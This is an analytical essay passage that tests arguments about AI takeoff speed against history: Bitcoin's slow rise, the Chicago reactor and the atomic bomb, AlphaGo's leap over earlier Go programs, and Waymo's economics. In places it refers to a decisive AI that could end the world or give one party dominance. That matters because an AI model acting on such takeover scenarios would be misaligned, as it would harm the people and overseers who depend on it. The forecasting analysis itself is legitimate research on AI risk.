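Bitcoin began with almost no value. In October 2009 a website offered about 1,300 bitcoins for a dollar, and in May 2010 a programmer in Florida paid 10,000 for two pizzas. The total value of all bitcoins first exceeded $1 trillion in February 2021, twelve years after the first block. That resembles Christiano's pattern of a weak start and a long climb, but the Wrights had to redesign their aircraft before it was useful, whereas Bitcoin's central mechanism worked from the first month and has changed little. The number of people willing to accept the coins grew, along with the exchanges and specialised computers that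 served them. Bitcoin's rise was slow because money is worth little until other people accept it, so an invention that is useful even if nobody else adopts it would not face the same delay.

Bitcoin's rise in price is also a problem for the view that investors recognize valuable inventions early. Nakamoto's paper and program were public from the start, and anyone could have bought coins in 2010 that later rose several hundred thousand times in value. Hindsight exaggerates the problem, since most of the digital currencies that followed became worthless and few buyers could have told which would succeed. Still, Christiano had allowed that an invention picked because it succeeded might return ten times its research cost, and Bitcoin returned far more if measured by its market value.

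Market value may be the wrong measure. The price of a bitcoin is what one holder will pay another, and much of the early buyers' gain came from later buyers. Christiano replied in 2021 that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of the time. Yudkowsky himself observed that its price had soared without much effect on housing or steel production. Bitcoin was a cheap idea that made its early owners extremely rich before most investors noticed it, but it had no visible effect on the growth of world output, the quantity used in Christiano's test of a slow takeoff.

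## The first nuclear reactor and the atomic bomb: weak versions without effect

The piles of uranium and graphite that physicists built before December 1942 are the clearest case of precursors that did almost nothing. They produced no useful power, though they differed from the first working reactor only in size, layout and purity. By contrast, the Wrights' gliders carried a pilot and e-gold moved money, so people got some use from them before the famous versions arrived.

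### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, particles that can split other uranium atoms. Some neutrons escape from the pile, and impurities or other atoms absorb some of the rest. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, the whole uranium project depended on getting k above 1.

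Suppose a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and gets no more from outside. After n generations it has 1,000 × kⁿ. After 1,000 generations, about 368 neutrons remain if k is 0.999, and there are about 2,717 if k is 1.001. A 0.2 per cent difference in k thus produces a sevenfold difference in neutrons. After 10,000 generations, the pile at 0.999 almost certainly has no neutrons left, while the pile at 1.001 has about 22 million.

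If a separate source keeps feeding neutrons into the pile, the number of neutrons below k = 1 settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the source supplies in each generation. That is ten times the supply at k = 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. The readings climb ever more steeply as k approaches 1, so someone who counts neutrons can see the threshold coming while the pile still produces no useful power.

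### What the early piles were worth

In about July 1941, Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University built an eight-foot graphite cube containing seven tons of uranium oxide. They put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how many neutrons reached various points, with and without the uranium. They used such measurements to calculate k for an infinitely large pile of the same design. That autumn Fermi reported a value of about 0.87, which meant that even an infinite pile could not have sustained a chain reaction. Smyth records that nobody could be certain k would ever exceed 1.

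Much of the remaining work was purification. The commercial oxide that gave a k of 0.87 contained 2 to 5 per cent impurities. By May 1942 suppliers had brought this below 1 per cent, and k rose to about 0.98. In July a still purer oxide gave 1.007, the first value above 1. Smyth reports that the physicists also varied the size, shape and spacing of the uranium lumps between experiments. Money and effort were steadily raising k, as the steady returns condition requires.

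None of these piles could have earned anything as a source of power, but they were valuable experiments because they showed which materials to buy and how large a working pile had to be. While Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 that autumn, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, they measured the neutrons at its centre as they added each layer. They then plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical size, and extended the line to predict which layer would make the pile critical. It became critical earlier than their most cautious estimates, at about three-quarters of the planned height.

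On 2 December 1942 the finished pile reached a k of 1.0006. Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that its neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. At that k a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. The reaction was this slow because about 1 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, some of them after as much as a minute. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that the safety margin was thin. If k had been about 0.65 per cent higher, the reaction would no longer have depended on the late neutrons, and it would have run away.

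Crossing the threshold did not make the pile useful either. It ran at half a watt on the first day and at 200 watts ten days later, and the team went no higher for fear of irradiating people nearby. Smyth estimated that at 200 watts it would have to run for at least 70,000 years to make the plutonium for one bomb. Producing a kilogram of plutonium a day required at least 500,000 kilowatts, or 2.5 million times as much power. A reactor had to reach criticality to be valuable, but the value came only after the government had built enormous plants.

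### What the bomb cost and how far it jumped

The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb and tested one on 16 July 1945, less than three years after Chicago Pile-1 first ran. It had cost about $2 billion at the time, which Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts at $20 billion in 1996 dollars. In the same dollars, the whole war cost the United States about $3.3 trillion, so the project took about 0.6 per cent of American war spending. But it cost nearly two-thirds as much as all the country's other bombs, mines and grenades, which came to $31.5 billion.

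In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945 and about 5 million times as powerful by 1960. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the first nuclear bombs with the trend since gunpowder and finds a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Leaving out gunpowder or assuming a straight-line trend still gives a jump of more than 3,000 years.

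The main cause of this jump was the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) reproduces a table in which the richest chemical fuel holds 142 megajoules per kilogram and the weakest nuclear material more than 580,000, with nothing in between. Grace argues that the threshold at k = 1 explains very little of the jump. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, and even if nuclear bombs had grown gradually in strength from then until 1945, each year would have brought about a thousand years of ordinary progress.

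The threshold also ruled out small test explosions. Engineers usually test a new explosive with a small charge, but a piece of uranium or plutonium below the critical mass doesn't explode at all, so the designers had to rely on theory and on experiments with tiny quantities, as Smyth explains.

A reader of Grace's post objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. A bomb made from impure plutonium can blow itself apart early and release less energy than a thousand tons of TNT, and the American army later had a small weapon, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of about ten tons. Someone replied that weak bombs matter only if they are easier to make than strong ones. Christiano (2018), in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, thought they were roughly as hard to make, because making a bomb weaker or less reliable doesn't make it much cheaper. On that view, spending half the budget, as the $X/2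 argument imagines, wouldn't have produced a bomb half as good.

### Destruction per dollar

The jump nearly disappears when AI Impacts measures explosive energy per dollar.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
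| American warheads planned in 2013 | $400 |

These figures are rough. The cost of making one more early bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot bound for Nagasaki whether he knew how much his bomb cost. The figures for ordinary explosives leave out casings and fuses, while those for atomic bombs cover the whole weapon. Even so, the first atomic bombs were clearly not a cheap source of explosive energy.

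AI Impacts cites this result to support its argument about guns, that buyers spend so much to cross a valuable threshold that cost-effectiveness hardly jumps. But Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, had already given a reason to doubt this reading. If cost-effectiveness stays smooth because people take up each project as soon as it is worthwhile, somebody should have considered the bomb earlier and found it slightly too expensive. Nobody did, and most physicists didn't think the bomb was possible until about 1939. Once governments took it seriously, they spent heavily almost at once. The similar prices may be partly a coincidence, because America was willing to pay a great deal for speed during the war.

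Energy is also a poor measure of what a military buyer wants. Christiano compared atomic bombs with the firebombing of cities by cost per person killed. He found that the wartime atomic bombs were roughly as expensive as firebombing when development costs were included. By 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 weapons, atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper. Delivery probably changed more abruptly, since one aircraft could now do as much damage as a large fleet, and Grace notes that aircraft and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they dropped.

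Christiano's rough guess was that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have allowed one country to dominate the others, but that a two-year lead would not. He thought no other technology had made so short a lead decisive. Several readers disagreed, because the United States had a lead of about four years and did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years and a month after the first American one. One reader explained that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs even in 1948, and slow aircraft to carry them. So although the bomb's power per kilogram jumped in a day, its military value took several years to build up.

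### Smooth physics and abrupt results

Yudkowsky's argument from the reactor doesn't depend on the bomb's cost-effectiveness. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he accepted that an almost critical pile came before the critical one and said it existed "one hour earlier". On the day of the experiment, Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little at a time, and after each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3.25 pm he ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the count kept climbing. Every physical quantity changed smoothly, but the pile's behaviour changed in kind because the chain reaction could now sustain itself.

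Yudkowsky infers from this that a smooth process can still have results that don't "look smooth to a human brain". People can always look back over a project and find earlier systems that resembled the final one, so finding them is no evidence that they had a similar effect.

The inference is a sound reply to anyone who concludes that effects will be smooth because inputs are. It doesn't establish how often such thresholds occur or whether AI has one. In 2008 Yudkowsky himself called the comparison with self-improving AI inexact, because a pile repeats the same reaction while an AI must find a new improvement each time. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world.

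In Christiano and colleagues, Christiano answered that the bomb is at the "outer limit" of what looks plausible. It took years and tens of billions in today's money to develop. He thought that after a few more years and tens of billions more, it offered a significant but not insane improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar. He also thought it no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was outspending nearly everyone on weapons. He first said that America was practically outspending the rest of the world combined, then corrected this to about 35 per cent of world munitions spending, with the Manhattan Project taking a couple of per cent of the total. When he asked for other technologies with such an abrupt impact, Yudkowsky named the Wright Flyer, which took far longer to matter.

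Yudkowsky suspected that this way of measuring could make anything look gradual. He said one could surely draw a graph in which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual, especially by dividing their destruction by a whole industry's spending. He has a point, because a bomb that destroys a city is just as deadly if it was expensive to build. But Christiano's point about spending still limits who could produce such a sudden advance. If a decisive AI resembled the bomb, its builder would probably be among the largest spenders in the field, rather than an unknown pair like the Wright brothers.

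### Who pays for a machine that does nothing yet

The argument from investment combines the claim that weaker versions will be valuable with the separate claim that nobody will fund the strong version unless weaker versions cover their own costs. Both were false in the nuclear case, since the piles were not valuable and the strong version was funded anyway.

The first payments were small. A Chicago group that studied beryllium as an alternative to graphite received $9,500 for the first seven months of 1941 and $30,000 for the next year. By the end of 1941 k was still only 0.87, below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. But physicists had estimated that a kilogram of uranium-235, the rarer form of uranium that splits easily, could explode with the force of 2,000 tons of TNT, and they thought a bomb was very probably feasible with either uranium-235 or plutonium. On that basis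 the government expanded the work, a year before anyone had produced a chain reaction. It was motivated by the expected value of the result and the fear that Germany would build a bomb first, not by sales.

The absence of weak versions may even have increased the spending. Grace compares the situation to a shop that sells toothpaste only by the bucket. Many customers would buy a bucket if they had no other choice, but they would buy a small tube if the shop stocked them. A government that could have bought a weak nuclear bomb for a modest sum might have stopped there for a while.

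More spending could still bring the bomb sooner. Grace reports that about half of the project's cost went on enriching uranium by several methods at once, and that later programmes in other countries were much cheaper. With half the money, the project might have pursued fewer methods and finished the same bomb later. This kind of steady return is awkward for the investment argument, because the smaller budget delays the strong version without producing a weaker one that anybody would use.

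A private company usually has less patience than a government at war. It can fund a project with no useful early versions only if its backers believe in the final result and have enough money to wait for it. Their early funding then pays for experiments instead of products in the years before the threshold. People who see the measurements from those experiments get some warning, but in this case they were working in secret.

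### A new principle or a larger version

How good a guide the bomb is to AI depends partly on whether AGI will work on a new principle. Ajeya Cotra had summarised Christiano's view as saying that new things first appear as poor, small-scale prototypes. In Christiano and colleagues, Rob Bensinger agreed that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones. But he said takeoff would be gradual only if the first AGI was also unimpressive compared with earlier AI, and he knew of no physical law that would ensure this. The first atomic bombs were crude by the standards of 1960 but thousands of times more powerful for their weight than any earlier bomb.

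Rohin Shah thought the atomic bomb was exceptional because it relied on new physics, and he doubted that AGI would involve anything similar. He argued that nobody would have expected anything special to happen when ordinary bombs first became large enough to demolish a football stadium. He asked why AGI should not simply be existing AI on a larger scale.

Bensinger was reasoning from human intelligence, and thought a better comparison was telling people in 1800 that a future bomb would use processes like those in the Sun. Shah answered that people in 1800 might reasonably have thought the Sun was a very large ordinary fire. If they knew it couldn't be, he said, they should have expected more from the bomb, but he knew of no similar clue about the human brain.

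Bensinger accepted that AGI might be mostly a bigger version of systems like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. But he wanted to be persuaded of that by facts about computing and human thought, not by the record of other inventions.

The history of the bomb supports Bensinger on method, because the physicists of 1941 predicted an enormous jump by measuring uranium, and a survey of earlier explosives would have misled them. It also shows the kind of evidence Shah was asking for. The physicists could state how much energy fission released and calculate what k would have to be, while Bensinger could point only to the difference between humans and other animals. Christiano thought this was a difference of degree that gradual improvements would probably cover. As more people worked on such improvements, he grew more confident that transformative AI would come from a giant industry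 rather than a single innovation.

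## Go programs: a large advance where little had been spent

Go programs improved suddenly in a field where hardly anyone had spent anything, whereas the atomic bomb came from one of the largest spenders in its field. Christiano thinks the low spending on Go explains the jump. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap. Two years later its successor won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky lists AlphaGo with the Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb as an advance that smooth trends don't prepare people for.

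Go programs surpassed the best human players years ago. Facebook (2018) reported that its open-source program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. It ran on a single graphics processor and took 50 seconds a move, while the players could think for as long as they liked. Strong Go programs are now free, and professionals train with them.

### A stone a year

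In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²³ in chess. Chess programs search only a limited number of moves ahead and then score the position they reach, but nobody had found a reliable way to score a Go position.

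From 2006, Go programmers avoided this problem by using Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each move leads to a win. It then spends more time on the moves that have done best so far.

In Go, the weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, each making up for a difference of about one amateur rank, or dan. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, a program called Zen reached 5 dan on an internet server in 2011, in games with 15 seconds a move. In 2012 it beat the professional Takemiya Masaki after starting with four extra stones, and a year later another program, Crazy Stone, beat a different professional with the same handicap. In 2014 Crazy Stone played a 6-dan amateur without a handicap and won the first game, but lost the match.

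In the 2021 discussions, Christiano estimated that Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. Few people were working on them, and he described the program Zen as mostly the work of a single programmer.

The Elo scale is more precise than stones because it predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If the difference is d, the stronger player's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 76 per cent for a lead of 200 points and 91 per cent for 400. DeepMind treated 230 points, or a 79 per cent chance of winning, as one stone.

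### What DeepMind added

DeepMind kept the tree search and added two neural networks. One of them, the policy network, identifies promising moves so that the search can skip most of the others. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games until it predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time. The best network from any other group reached 44.4 per cent. DeepMind then improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself.

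The value network estimates who will win from a given position, the scoring method that Go programs had lacked. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network had played against itself.

In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone when that program started with a four-stone handicap in its favour. A larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in a match in October 2015.

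*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes AlphaGo Zero, a program trained without any human games. It uses a single network to suggest moves and predict the winner, and begins by playing at random. Before each move, a tree search guided by the network usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the search's choice and its prediction of the winner is closer to the actual result. The next search starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won all 100 games against that version.

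The ratings in the table come from Silver and colleagues, except Crazy Stone's, which is approximate and comes from a chart by DeepMind (2017). The table also lists the processors each version used in play. Tensor processing units (TPUs) are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Program | Learned from | Processors | Elo rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | mostly tree search | one machine | about 1,900 | beat a professional with four stones, 2013 |
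| AlphaGo Fan | human games, then self-play | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 | beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | the same, with larger networks | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games, then Zero's method | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 |

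In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Existing chess programs were superhuman, but people had tuned them to chess, and adapting them to another game would have taken a great deal of work.

### How far ahead of the trend

Christiano first guessed that DeepMind's best system was about five years ahead of its nearest competition, but he got a larger number when he calculated the lead using Elo points. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the strongest DeepMind system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. DeepMind achieved it in about five, which put it about 11 years ahead of the earlier trend.

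Christiano subtracted at least two years from his estimate because DeepMind's program used more powerful hardware during play. He also thought that self-play inflates ratings at the top of the scale. Programs that learned from similar games have similar weaknesses, so a new version may beat its predecessor by more than it would beat an unrelated opponent of the same strength. A gap of 3,200 points would mean that the weaker program wins about one game in 100 million. Nobody can measure that directly, so the figure comes from adding up smaller gaps, which also adds up their errors. These adjustments brought his estimate to between seven and nine years. He later gave about ten as his best guess overall, without showing how he reached that number, and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5".

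The estimated lead depends a good deal on the starting year. The 3,200-point gain is close to the gap between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone in DeepMind's chart, but DeepMind tested the latest version of Crazy Stone available in 2015. If the count starts in 2015 instead of 2012, the gain took only two years, and the lead before any discount is 14 years instead of 11. If the count starts in 2012 but the earlier rate of progress is taken as one stone a year, at 230 points a stone, instead of 200 points a year, the lead falls to about nine years. Ten years is a reasonable middle figure, but an error of several years either way would not be surprising.

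Ten years would also put Go at the threshold that AI Impacts uses for a large discontinuity.

### Yudkowsky's complaint about the measure

When Christiano first gave his estimate in stones, Yudkowsky was suspicious and asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He worried that people can "fiddle their hindsight" until they find a measure that makes a leap look predictable. He also doubted that the older programs had reached 5 dan, since the tests might have used unusually short games. He had some reason for this doubt, because Zen earned that rank at 15 seconds a move.

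Christiano replied that by "a stone" he meant only a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before anyone knew about AlphaGo. The old trend was therefore not drawn with hindsight. But his estimate of the lead doubled when he switched to the measure Yudkowsky preferred.

DeepMind's own handicap tests also show how much the choice matters. According to Okun's report from a Go conference in May 2017, AlphaGo project leader David Silver said that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to Zen or Crazy Stone, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. That makes ten stones in all, or ten years at the old rate. The Elo gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Master is about 2,960 points, or nearly 13 stones at 230 points a stone. Silver warned that the handicaps in these tests might not match human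 handicaps. Professionals suggested that AlphaGo plays slackly when ahead. If so, a version that receives stones may waste them, and even the ten-stone figure would overstate the gap.

Christiano also thought the event was less dramatic than it seemed because top professionals differ little in strength, so a steadily improving program passes all of them in a short time. He thought DeepMind beat the best human only slightly early, and that the real surprise was how far past the best human it went. The ratings only partly support this. A program rated 1,900 in 2012 and gaining 200 points a year would have reached about 2,700 by March 2016. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, about five years ahead of that trend. Later in the conversation, Christiano acknowledged that he had understated this part of the gap.

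Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody in AI had announced in early 2015 that programs would beat professionals that year and the champions the year after. Skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo about a 20 per cent chance against Lee Sedol. But Yudkowsky had not disagreed with them at the time, and he said that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the trend that would break. The match was therefore evidence against trusting the trend, but it did not show that his own view would have predicted the result.

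### A laboratory among hobbyists

Christiano attributes the leap to who was competing. When individual programmers have been setting the records, easy gains remain, and a large laboratory can take the record by making many of them at once. He and Yudkowsky came to call this "pulling an AlphaGo".

Go programmers reacted in much the same way. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, announced its win over Fan Hui on the programmers' mailing list in January 2016. One member remarked on the "surprising power of the cloud", and another noticed that the congratulations had to go to a team instead of one person. The paper on AlphaGo Zero has 17 authors.

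DeepMind's money contributed more to the advance through training, and through paying a team to try many designs, than through computing power during play. The single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against programs running on computers with the same specifications. Running AlphaGo on many machines let it beat the single-machine version in 77 per cent of games, an advantage of about 210 Elo points, or one stone. AlphaGo Zero later used a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee and won every game against it.

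Silver and colleagues found that switching to a newer design, the residual network, added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Each change equaled three years of progress at the old rate. Residual networks came from image recognition, where many well-funded groups had been competing, so DeepMind could apply to Go what others had already paid to develop.

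Weaker versions of DeepMind's approach existed shortly before AlphaGo, as Christiano would expect. Other groups had trained networks to choose Go moves, and the best of these won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, a good open-source program, without any search. DeepMind's policy network won 85 per cent under the same conditions. The earlier networks had almost no commercial value, and AlphaGo itself had almost none as a Go program. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, talked about using its methods in medicine and energy. The early funding condition failed in Go because an investor who wanted to make money from Go had no reason to spend much on it.

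### The same method in chess

If the jump was large because little had been invested in Go, the same method should have gained much less in chess, which had received more investment. Charles Babbage and Alan Turing both worked on chess machines, and chess later became the standard challenge for AI researchers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 100 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

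Chess programs' ratings have risen fairly smoothly, with no jump equal to more than ten years' progress. Yudkowsky had guessed that the curve would jump a little for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion.

AlphaZero provides a more direct comparison. It played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none, according to *truth from zero* (2017). Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. In Go, DeepMind's methods had produced a lead of more than 3,000 Elo points over the older programs.

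Go programs also gained a larger lead over human players than chess programs did, and in less time. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the best chess program about 600 rating points above Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, twenty years after Deep Blue. AlphaGo Zero was about 1,500 points above Ke Jie, the top Go player, only two years after the first win over a professional.

This is good evidence for Christiano's explanation, but investment was not the only difference between the games. Very strong chess players draw most of their games, which keeps rating gaps small however well one of them plays, whereas Go has almost no draws. A method that learns to score positions also had more to add in Go, because existing Go programs scored them poorly while chess programs already did so reasonably well. Part of the leap in Go may have come from solving that hard problem, and it is difficult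 to say how much sooner hobbyists with more money would have solved it. Yudkowsky added that DeepMind by then wanted simpler code that could play more games, rather than the greatest possible strength at chess.

AlphaZero may have been a leap in playing several games with one program, and AI Impacts also asked whether anyone had been trying hard to do that before. The group had not investigated, but said that a large jump on a measure people had already worked on would make it expect more jumps around AGI.

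### What follows when spending is enormous

Christiano concluded from cases like Go that large jumps come mostly in areas where few people work, and that they usually only reach levels that don't matter much, which is also why few people work there. In 2021 he saw long, steady effort in translation and image recognition, and no such jumps. He thought a leap like AlphaGo's could be prevented without trillions of dollars, as long as large laboratories were already competing for the record.

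With companies now spending enormous sums on AI, Christiano's explanation predicts that the leading general systems will improve in fairly modest steps and that no newcomer will suddenly be ten years ahead. Big surprises should come in applications that few people have paid for, which included mathematics as well as Go. Christiano made an exception for automated AI research. If it turned out to be like Go, and spending on it went from what a few individuals spend to $10 billion at Google within a few years, progress at the end could be faster than he usually forecasts.

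Yudkowsky answered that total spending on AI is a poor guide to spending on the one path that matters, which might lie in a neglected part of the industry. Go illustrates his point, because in 2015 technology companies were already investing heavily in neural networks, but hardly any of that money had gone to Go. The spending elsewhere made the leap larger by giving DeepMind better networks and chips.

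Christiano thought that a technique crucial for general problem-solving would probably also help with the things people already use machine learning for, because "it's all the same stuff". Companies would then find it and pay to develop it. The argument is stronger for general abilities than for narrow ones. Skill at Go had no other use, so nobody felt the lack of it. AI developers, however, would want an AI that was good at AI research for their own work, so they are unlikely to leave that application to hobbyists. They could still spend heavily on it and miss the approach that works, as Langley did with flight.

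## Driverless cars: how much a nearly sufficient system earns

In September 2021, Yudkowsky said in Christiano and colleagues that GPT-3 had very few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a driverless car that does very well in 99 per cent of road situations, and called such a car "economically almost worthless". Christiano replied that GPT-3 was also "still really dumb", which he thought mattered far more than whether it covered every case.

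A week earlier, in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky had also argued that a company whose AI was about to end the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. Christiano thought driverless cars would very probably be in broad use by the time such an AI existed, so the company would only need permission to improve them. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to their different timelines, and granted that ten years would be enough for approval in many countries.

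The two claims concern different conditions. The graded value condition fails if nobody would pay for a 99 per cent car, and the release condition fails if people would pay but the law forbids the sale. The developer earns nothing in either case. Better engineering solves the first problem, but the second remains until the law permits the sale.

Within a minute of calling the car almost worthless, Yudkowsky added that it would work in a new city where fences kept out every other vehicle. He said this would bring big economic gains, but that our society would never build the city. In a later comment he guessed that existing technology could bring in $10 billion a year if people built cities around it, and he worried that somebody might find a less regulated niche worth as much. So even on his account, the 99 per cent car had value but lacked a suitable place to drive.

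### Fifteen cities without fences

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis in existing cities with nobody in the driver's seat. It grew out of a research project that Google started in 2009. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. By February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and by the end of October it operated in 15 American cities.

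Tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began admitting them in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone with the app could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa.

The fleet is still tiny. Der letzte Führerscheinneuling's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), a German blog post, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Smaller cities bring the total to roughly 4,000, in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles.

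Christiano had described progress in self-driving as "a long slog" without big jumps, and the record fits that well. He also expected "robot cars driving everywhere", which hasn't happened yet. Five years after the conversation, driverless taxis are ordinary in parts of some cities, but most Americans don't live near one.

### Making the task smaller

Waymo has spent years improving its car, but it has also made the car's job easier by limiting where it drives. The 12 areas for which the German post gives a size cover about 1,500 square miles in total, or roughly one two-thousandth of the contiguous United States. The car has to cope only with the streets inside these areas, which Waymo maps in advance. A mountain track in Montana may be among the 1 per cent of situations the car can't handle, but no passenger can ask to go there. Waymo enlarges the areas as the car improves. In October 2026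 it added nearly 250 square miles in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo can also narrow the task again when something goes wrong. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the figures that Waymo must file with the state's regulator. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July 2026. Its rides in California fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip, although the data can't prove it. If he is right, Waymo kept nearly nine-tenths of its peak rides after losing freeways, which is evidence against the idea that an incomplete driverless car is worth almost nothing.

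When a Waymo car gets stuck, it stops and a member of the company's remote staff helps it. This happened 161,824 times in California between July and September, about four times for every hundred rides or once every 206 miles. So a car that quite often needs help is good enough to sell, provided it can recognise the difficulty and stop safely, and a person responds. Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the average car needed help less than once a day, and a small staff can look after a large fleet.

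Other companies sell much weaker systems that need a person in the driver's seat. Mobileye, an Israeli firm, makes cameras and chips that warn drivers of danger and brake for them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes on most roads, while the driver watches, ready to take over.

| Product | What covers the cases the system can't handle | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
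| Driver assistance (Mobileye) | the driver, who does most of the driving | revenue of about $2.1 billion in 2023 |
| Supervised self-driving (Tesla) | the driver, who watches | $99 a month from each American subscriber, at the price Tesla set in 2024 |
| Driverless taxis (Waymo) | chosen streets and remote staff | at most $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Yudkowsky's new city | fences that keep out other vehicles | none, since nobody has built it |

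Yudkowsky's fenced city belongs in the table because it works the same way as the other entries. He saw that a 99 per cent car would make money in a simpler world, but he underestimated how much a company could simplify the existing one by choosing its streets and hiring some helpers.

### Earnings against spending

The $372 million is the revenue of Other Bets, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo, and includes sales of internet services. Hong reports that the division lost $2.05 billion in the same three months, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. It spent about $6.50 for every dollar it took in, though some of that spending went to other projects and to Waymo's expansion.

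Investors have put far more into Waymo than its service earns. The company has raised about $27 billion in four rounds since 2020. The latest round, in February 2026, raised $16 billion and valued Waymo at $126 billion. In October, Waymo borrowed another $5 billion. At the present rate, it would take about 18 years to earn back the $27 billion, even if all of the division's revenue were Waymo's and the taxis cost nothing to run.

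Buyers of Waymo's shares are paying for the profits of a later service that runs in many more cities at lower cost. Most of the $126 billion valuation is therefore the expected value of the strong system, and it is little evidence of what the nearly sufficient one is worth. Driverless cars have plainly attracted early funding, as the atomic bomb did, but the $X/2 argument also requires the weaker version to pay for itself.

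Mobileye is closer to what the argument describes. Its technology can't drive a car across town, yet its 2023 revenue was higher than the about $1.5 billion that Other Bets now takes in each year. A much less capable product can bring in more revenue if it fits into millions of ordinary cars while the more capable one works in only a few thousand.

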